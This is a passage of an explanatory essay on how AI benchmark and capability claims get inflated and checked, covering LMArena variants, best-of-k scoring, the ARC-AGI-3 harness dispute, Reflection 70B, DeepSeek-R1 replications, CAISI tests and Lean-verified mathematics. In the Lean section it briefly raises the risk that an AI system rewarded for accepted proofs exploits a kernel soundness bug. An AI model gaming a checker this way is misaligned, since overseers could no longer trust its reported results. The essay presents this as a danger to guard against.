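Luck inflates the best score among several equally good models, as it does on a private test set. With 27 variants, the best score is on average about two standard deviations of noise above their true level. To see how large the noise is, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, without telling LMArena. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between its two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which means a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 such entries would therefore gain about 22 points, which implies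 that it would win 53% of votes against a model that is actually its equal.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores agreed within their margins of error. They did, but a developer with many entries can exploit those margins.

LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues summarised their simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes the standard deviation falls to about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14.

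Private testing could therefore probably help a developer less through luck than through real differences in how much voters like each variant. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Helping developers find their best model is a good thing, as LMArena argues, provided that the developer releases the winner and that winning votes on the Arena means being more useful elsewhere. Nobody has published the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so outsiders can't work out how much Meta gained.

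Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. To test the effect of such data, they trained a model on a mix with no Arena data and on another with 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, was 23.5% with the first mix and 49.9% with the second, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

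The researchers wanted the Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, for instance at three at a time. It has done neither. The rules of April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants in private, receive the results confidentially and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Other rules did change:

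- A developer that wants a model ranked shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If it turns out to be different, Arena removes it until it can test the public one.
- If a model collected votes while it was secret, its score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

The first rule directly addresses what happened with Maverick, and the second removes most of the luck, but readers still can't tell whether a model was its developer's first entry or its twenty-seventh.

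### What repeated attempts do to a score

On the Arena, the attempts were different versions of a model. More often, one model makes several attempts at the same question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a p = 0.1 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k = 32 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%.

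The model deserves credit for 97% only if the user can recognise the right answer. In programming, the user may have tests that show which attempt works, and a user who can pay for 32 attempts then gets a working program 97% of the time. Without such a check, the user has 32 answers, about three of them right, and cannot tell which. A developer with the answer key could report 97% in both cases.

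The formula also overstates the gain when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. With p = 0.559 and k = 4, the formula gives 96%, but Sol solved only 68.7% within four attempts because it kept failing on the same tasks. Readers can't convert a four-attempt score into a single-attempt score, so developers need to publish both, as OpenAI did here.

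If each attempt has a 0.1 probability of success, it takes ten attempts on average to get one success, so the price of a single successful run understates the cost of a result. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68 unsolved mathematics problems in FrontierMath Erdős at up to $300 per attempt, but that the total cost passed $220,000 when runs that didn't count towards the official score were included. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems attempted, which was about 4,000 for the mathematics results OpenAI posted in October 2026.

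### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's third benchmark, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. The score reflects more than the share of games solved, because it compares the number of actions a model takes with the median among people who finished the same level. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out.

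On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 99.9%. The foundation had tested the model itself, on hidden games, and on the same day published a score of 62.7% as well. Both scores are correct. The foundation had run Astra in two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists all twelve results:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
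| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The difference is in what the model can remember. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so for every move the harness has to send it whatever it should know about the game so far. Models like Astra also write out private reasoning before they act. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the foundation's harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest parts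 disappeared too. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move.

The adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the adapter replaces it with a summary (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

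This is also why Astra's better score cost less. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.66 times as fast. In the standard harness, running Astra at maximum effort cost about half as much as running it with no reasoning, apparently because it needed far fewer steps.

The foundation runs each setting only once, so small differences in the table mean little. The harness effect is far too large to be noise from single runs. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

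### Which score describes the model

The foundation considers the standard harness fair because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should manage under these conditions and decide for itself what to write down. Readers can also mistakenly credit a model with people's problem-solving built into a harness. The Decoder reported that in a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had hand-crafted a harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

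OpenAI argues that the adapter contains no such cleverness, because it has no information about the games. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, and any developer can switch them on. Its models are trained to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which the standard harness discards, so the harness tests them under conditions that few customers would choose. Those conditions are also odd for a comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago.

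According to Noqta, François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder and creator of the ARC-AGI tests, rules out harnesses made specially to solve the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings open to all customers, if the settings and cost are reported. His rule permits the adapter. The foundation now publishes both scores, labelled separately.

OpenAI has the better argument if the claim is that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. Developers who buy Astra can also use the retained reasoning, and the two together scored nearly perfectly on hidden games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored 99.9% while the product on sale is a model. OpenAI also offers the rest of the system to every customer, which weakens this objection.

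Astra's 99.9% is the wrong figure to support the claim that it is far better than other models. OpenAI's launch table listed it beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, and OpenAI mentioned only in a footnote that Astra used a different one. OpenAI had tested Sol with retained reasoning in July, but the table doesn't include that result. TNW repeated the comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it to 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also reported that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Opus 5's 30.2% therefore understates what a system built on it can do, although TNW doesn't report whether Nvidia designed the harness specifically for these games.

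Even the lower score is impressive. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which the foundation considers harder than the hidden ones. Running in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

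After the launch, Chollet said progress had been "twice as fast" as he expected and moved his AGI forecast closer, according to Pixel Magazine, which gives no new date. A Hacker News thread with comments by intenex and others quotes a February 2026 post in which Chollet expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year" and warned that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted it. Saturation took about seven months with the adapter, but Astra hadn't saturated the benchmark in the standard harness, so whether his forecast was too slow also depends on the harness. Neither Chollet's co-founder Mike Knoop nor the foundation called the result AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world.

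### What a full disclosure would list

Eight items would have prevented most of these misunderstandings:

1. **Model version.** This includes the reasoning setting, and whether customers can use the same version. Meta's model name contained the word "Experimental", which was too vague to tell readers that the public would get something else.
2. **Prompts.** For one coding test, OpenAI printed the extra instructions it had given Astra, such as to avoid creating needless test files, and stated that it hadn't optimised them for the test.
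3. **Tools and harness.** If a table compares models run in different harnesses, the label belongs beside the score.
4. **Attempts.** Readers need both the number of tries per question and the number of model versions the developer tested before choosing one.
5. **Selection rule.** OpenAI states that its launch scores are "the maximum at any effort".
6. **Tokens.** Prices change, as the repeated repricing of o3's runs showed, but a token count stays comparable for the same model.
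7. **Cost.** The total should include runs that didn't count towards the score.
8. **Failures.** These include crashed runs, unanswered questions and results the developer withdrew.

Choosing the best of the six adapter scores added only 1.6 points to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, compared with their average of 98.3%. This selection rule may also explain why the score changed between the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch and the published post, which looked suspicious. The draft gave 98.6%, the foundation's result at maximum effort, and the post gave the higher result at high effort.

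ARC Prize's reporting on Astra covers nearly the full list. ARC Prize named both harnesses, gave the cost of every run and published replays of the games, and its testing code is open. But all twelve Astra runs cost more than $10,000, the most that ARC Prize's testing policy still allows for a run on the hidden set. That limit kept o3's more expensive run off the leaderboard in 2024.

OpenAI's launch post is a weaker example because some of its numbers kept changing. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test fell from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and returned to 4.2% by the next evening. Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI later said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. OpenAI attributed the changes to noise and to corrections meant to reflect the available models. Vincent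 Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard that already covers much of this list, though only for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It draws on 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under its checklist, developers should report the exact model version, the techniques used to get its best performance, the number of test questions, the number of runs, the statistical uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. Where publishing a detail would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show it to an outside body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then provides a statement for the report.

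Most of these items would suit any capability claim, and the researchers expect the standard to be fairly simple to extend to other fields. The standard's summary checklist omits cost and the number of model versions a developer tried before choosing one, so it might not have exposed Meta's 27 variants.

Evidence on compliance is patchy but consistent. McCaslin and colleagues, citing three earlier reviews, write that companies' model reports often omit basic details of method. A year later, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy read the technical report on Astra for Forlini's article. They found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions, for the internal hallucination test whose result had halved and then doubled again.

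## Repeating tests on released weights, from Reflection 70B to DeepSeek-R1

Readers still have to trust a developer's account of its settings, attempts and costs. If the developer releases the model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can check the scores. The developer can change or withdraw a model it hosts, but not a copy someone has downloaded. Testers can rerun the published benchmark or try the model on new questions that never leave their own machines. They can also look for contamination by measuring the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of a test question, since memorised text tends to get an unusually high probability. Biologists gained similar freedom when DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code.

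### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". HyperWrite had trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to correct its own mistakes before answering, using synthetic data from another startup, Glaive AI. Shumer published high scores on six benchmarks, and the weights were posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

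The claim was in doubt about a day after it was made. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested Reflection on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. It found that Reflection scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposed to improve on.

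Shumer replied that the upload had damaged the weights and that HyperWrite's internal version was better. Artificial Analysis then tested that version through a private interface. It did well, though not as well as announced. However, Artificial Analysis couldn't verify which model it was testing, and asked why HyperWrite had published a different one.

Some users accused the hosted service of passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. One of them, posting in gileneo's forum thread *Report*, cited how the service divided text into tokens. This can be a useful clue because model families divide text differently, so a ten-token limit will cut off the same answer at different places. Another user objected that anyone could download and run the model, but the accusation was about the service, which outsiders couldn't inspect.

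Shumer apologised on 10 September. In early October Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published an explanation, new weights, the training data and the test code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives both sets of scores:

| Benchmark | Announced | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
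| GPQA (graduate science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the test code for the inflated results on MATH and GSM8K, and admitted that nobody had checked whether the public files worked before the launch. He denied that the service had ever used Claude, although he could reproduce some of the behaviour that had made people suspicious.

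Many people weren't convinced. One Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model that fitted his explanation. Testing the October weights can't rule this out, because it measures what those weights can do, not whether HyperWrite had them in September. If HyperWrite had published a hash of its internal weights with the announcement, anyone could have checked whether the October files matched. The hash still would not have shown which model the service was running.

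### DeepSeek-R1 holds up

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek presented R1 as roughly equal to OpenAI's o1. It reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, compared with 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, compared with 75.7% for o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 is hard to access from mainland China.

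Within two weeks of R1's release, Hugging Face had rerun one of DeepSeek's mathematics benchmarks on six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. *Open R1* (2025) extends the comparison to four benchmarks. Across the 24 pairs of scores, Hugging Face's were on average half a point lower than DeepSeek's, though 11 were higher. The largest gap was on AIME, where one model scored 63.0% in Hugging Face's test and 70.0% in DeepSeek's. Epoch AI tested the full R1 on GPQA Diamond and got 71.7%, almost exactly DeepSeek's figure.

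DeepSeek also claimed that a model can learn to reason by trial and error, without human examples of reasoning. In this method the model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each a reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its "advantage":

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

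If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a starting model that sometimes answers correctly. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that this kind of training raised the AIME score of R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

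Finished weights don't record how a developer produced them, so other people had to repeat the training to test this claim. Hugging Face planned to do so in three steps and by May 2025 had completed the first, training its own small model on R1's answers. The result slightly beat DeepSeek's equivalent on three benchmarks and scored 4.5 points lower on the fourth. This confirms that R1's answers are useful training data, but it doesn't test how R1 itself learned. Small experiments came closer to testing that. One of them, TinyZero, reproduced the basic effect in a model with 3 billion parameters for less than $30, according to Hugging Face's *Open-R1*.

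*Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek added technical details and toned down language that made the model sound human. The published version also gives the number of answers DeepSeek sampled per question on each of its main benchmarks. Hugging Face previously had to guess these numbers.

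One referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, praised DeepSeek's openness but doesn't think the results establish that R1 reasons as people do. He told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, that the training rewards everything the model writes on the way to a correct answer, including dead ends, so the written reasoning needn't reflect how the model got there. He added that a fixed benchmark can't distinguish reasoning from memory. DeepSeek had deleted training texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, about six million of them in mathematics alone. But it concedes in the *Nature* paper's supplement that paraphrased questions would get past this filter, and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated.

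### Training cost and training data

R1's test scores were easy to check, but investors responded mostly to its cost. Nvidia and Broadcom lost $800 billion in market value in one day, NBC New York reported, as traders reacted to the idea that DeepSeek had built a leading model for about $6 million. That figure was the $5.576 million cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, and DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The January paper didn't give R1's own training cost. The *Nature* version puts it at $294,000, for 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure in headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* is therefore only about 5% of the combined $5.87 million for V3 and R1, even with earlier research and experiments excluded.

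The weights do allow a rough check of the V3 figure, because they reveal the model's size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At $2 an hour, $5.576 million buys 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so each chip must have performed about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is a third of the chip's maximum speed at 16-bit precision and a sixth of its maximum at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work, and neither fraction is remarkable. Epoch AI wrote in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* that the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive.

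However, the number of tokens is DeepSeek's own claim, and nobody can learn from the weights how many failed runs came first. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. This is compatible with the $5.576 million, which covers a single training run rather than the whole company's equipment, but the larger figure is a much better guide to whether a newcomer could do the same.

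Outsiders can't check the training data either, because DeepSeek published only samples. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models. Those pages could have helped R1 indirectly by improving V3's guesses before the trial and error began. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another referee, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but told Scientific American that other laboratories' replications suggest it didn't need to. The replications make DeepSeek's account more plausible but don't confirm it.

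### The US government's tests

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported on tests that compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1) with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one US model cost 35% less to run, on average, than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance.

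CAISI isn't neutral. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its press release quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates". But others can download the same weights and rerun the public benchmarks. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, also found a lag, placing DeepSeek's mid-2025 models level with the best models of late 2024.

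The clearest disagreement with the company came over DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. DeepSeek's figures put V4 level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old, while CAISI (2026) placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, and V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on three mathematics benchmarks, but it fell behind on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the puzzles o3 attempted, V4 solved 46% of the semi-private set, against 63% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating code between programming languages, V4 scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6.

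DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited it, trained towards familiar public tests, or built a model that really is better at mathematics than at long programming tasks. CAISI's results don't distinguish between these explanations. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it can't have picked them to make V4 look bad. DeepSeek can't check PortBench, but V4 also lagged on ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation owns.

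### How often self-reported scores are inflated

V4's GPQA score survived a rerun even though CAISI rejected the broader claim. Epoch AI made the same check for eight developers. It took the best model from each that it had tested itself on GPQA Diamond, and compared its own score with the developer's:

| Model | Self-reported | Epoch AI | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
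| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference between the two scores by the standard error. A result beyond about ±1.96 would be statistically significant, but all were within ±1. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

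The comparison could detect only large exaggerations, because a score had to be four to six points above Epoch AI's for the difference to be statistically significant. Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without it, the remaining seven scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a margin of error of about two points. That is compatible with complete honesty or a slight tendency to report lucky results, but not with typical inflation of five points.

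Eight models are also a small sample. Even if none of the eight developers inflates its scores, up to 31% of similar developers could be doing so, at 95% confidence. These eight are large companies that expect others to rerun their tests, and a multiple-choice test needs little added software, which leaves less room for scores to vary. Still, the result agrees with the much larger rerun of coding benchmarks, which reproduced nearly all the published scores. Reflection 70B seems to have been unusual. Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch AI's check even though Meta had promoted it with a different version's Arena rank, so most misleading announcements probably contain accurate numbers.

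### Hardware, settings and closed models

Testing a model can still be expensive when its weights are released. Hugging Face could fit the full R1 on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips but needed 32 to run it efficiently. At the rent DeepSeek assumed, $2 per chip per hour, 32 chips cost about $1,500 a day. R1's answers also averaged about 6,000 tokens, so each question took a long time.

Test settings can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test of another Chinese open-weight model, mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that the developer recommended. Hugging Face reran one small R1 model twice on the same benchmark and got 85.8% and 88.6%. It suggested that its scores differed from DeepSeek's because the two had sampled different numbers of answers per question. That can't easily explain the seven-point gap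 on AIME, because the *Nature* supplement gives the number as 64, as Hugging Face had guessed. With 64 answers to each of 30 problems, chance should move a score by only about one point, so the software or some other setting probably differed.

A rerun may fail because the tester set the model up incorrectly. CAISI guards against this by first reproducing one or two of the developer's scores. This is sensible, but a tester who adjusts the settings until the result matches the developer's score has not tested that score independently.

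Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so outsiders have to pay to send questions through an interface. Half the models in Epoch AI's comparison were closed. Testers who use an interface don't need their own hardware to run the model, but they can't see which model is answering. The company may have updated or compressed it, or added filters and hidden instructions. If the weights are public, testers can check by sending the same prompts to a local copy and comparing the answers. Otherwise, they have to trust the company unless they have cryptographic proof of which model ran.

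As with o3, the version an official evaluator tests may not be on sale. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

Closed models are also the strongest. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and rated it as capable as GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier.

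## Machine-checked proofs and OpenAI's mathematics results

Outsiders can rarely rerun a closed model on their own terms, but they can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. OpenAI made three large claims about mathematics between October 2025 and October 2026. It withdrew the first and published proofs that a computer can check for all of the second and part of the third.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

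Thomas Bloom maintains an online database of the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. In an October 2025 post, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved ones. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing.

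The database listed a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution, even if someone had already published one. Catching Weil's mistake required knowing this definition. Checking the mathematics more carefully wouldn't have helped, because a published solution can be correct.

### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that someone, usually with a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is now the most widely used program for this, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. A very small Lean proof looks like this:

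```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement stands before the `:=` and the proof after it. The proof here is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which amounts to the claim that both sides are the same thing once worked out. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and a "successor" operation that adds one, and it defines addition by two rules: n + 0 = n, and n + succ(m) = succ(n + m). The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, can apply these rules one at a time:

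2 + 2 = succ(2 + 1) = succ(succ(2 + 0)) = succ(succ(2)) = 4

The two sides match, so the kernel accepts the proof. Anyone who typed 5 in place of 4 would get an error.

Lean users write long proofs by calling programs known as tactics, which search for the missing steps, instead of writing out every elementary step themselves. A tactic can be huge and badly written, and an AI system can choose which tactics to use, but the result must still be a complete proof made of elementary steps, and the kernel checks each one. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects it. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel, which is far smaller than the software around it.

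An author can still cheat by using the Lean command `sorry`, which leaves a gap in the proof to fill in later, or by declaring a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Both are visible in the code, and Lean can list the gaps and axioms that a theorem depends on, so checkers look at that list early.

The kernel can also have bugs. Kevin Buzzard, a formalisation expert at Imperial College London, discusses this danger in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean has already had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false statement through, and an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might find and exploit another. The usual protection is to export the proof's elementary steps and run them through independently written checkers, so that a false proof would have to get past several programs with different code.

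### Ten results for $2,000

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. In one, Astra constructed a group that is not sofic. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetries, and a group is sofic, in SiliconANGLE's analogy, if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate it. Every group anyone had previously examined was sofic, but since 1999 nobody had been able to prove that all groups are. OpenAI published 249 pages of manuscripts, along with Lean proofs of all ten results. None of the proofs contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

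OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a total cost of roughly $2,000 for all ten results, or about $200 each on average. SiliconANGLE also reported that sum for all ten, but Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title as OpenAI's, took OpenAI to mean up to $2,000 for each result.

OpenAI calculated the figure by pricing Astra's tokens at the rates of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure covers only the search for solutions, not writing the manuscripts, which people did with the model's help, or translating the arguments into Lean, which the model did afterwards. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

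### What a Lean proof leaves open

The kernel settles whether the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Outsiders still have to find out whether that statement means what mathematicians intended, whether the result is new, whether the paper credits earlier work, and how the developer got the proof.

Errors in a formal statement can be hard to see. Lean's website shows a short proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. It defines a prime as a number above 1 that no smaller number above 1 divides. If the definition didn't require a prime to be above 1, then 1 would count as a prime, because no number is both above 1 and smaller than 1. Since 1 divides everything, the theorem would become trivial, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it.

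People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it uses. This is much easier if the definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which many mathematicians have already examined. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions that Buzzard recommends asking about AI-written code. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? A program called comparator can check the last two, but a person who knows the subject has to check the first.

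A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof published beside it. Between its August and October releases, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. It had certified the result in Lean. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem stands, and Hales includes it in a list of formalised results, but Lean never checked the argument given in the paper.

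Outsiders check whether a result is new by searching the literature and asking specialists. OpenAI first described its August problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step towards the non-sofic group combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. So the theorem was new, but the claim of a decade without progress was wrong, and OpenAI changed the wording.

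Credit has to be checked separately, because a new theorem can rest on someone else's argument. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the August proof on sphere packing (how densely balls fit together in high dimensions) presented an argument from his 2016 paper with a collaborator as its own. He called this research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was milder about the paper on the non-sofic group. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute ideas in it, and blamed "the big PR machine". OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. In practice, this check depends on mathematicians recognising ideas from their own or their colleagues' earlier work.

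Outsiders have the least evidence about how a developer found a proof. As at the olympiad, the finished proof doesn't show how many attempts or hints it took, so outsiders need the prompts and logs. In August OpenAI released the model's own account of its thinking for each result, but Willison still wanted the prompts.

The Navier–Stokes result led to a similar dispute that is harder to settle. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegation. The proof can't show whether it is true, but the company's internal records might.

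### 372 results from 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted its largest release, the work of another unreleased model. The best-known result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis puts all the non-trivial zeros on the line with real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Before that, nobody had been able to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width. The release in numbers, mostly from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*:

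| | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a claimed result | 372 |
| Claimed as full solutions | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
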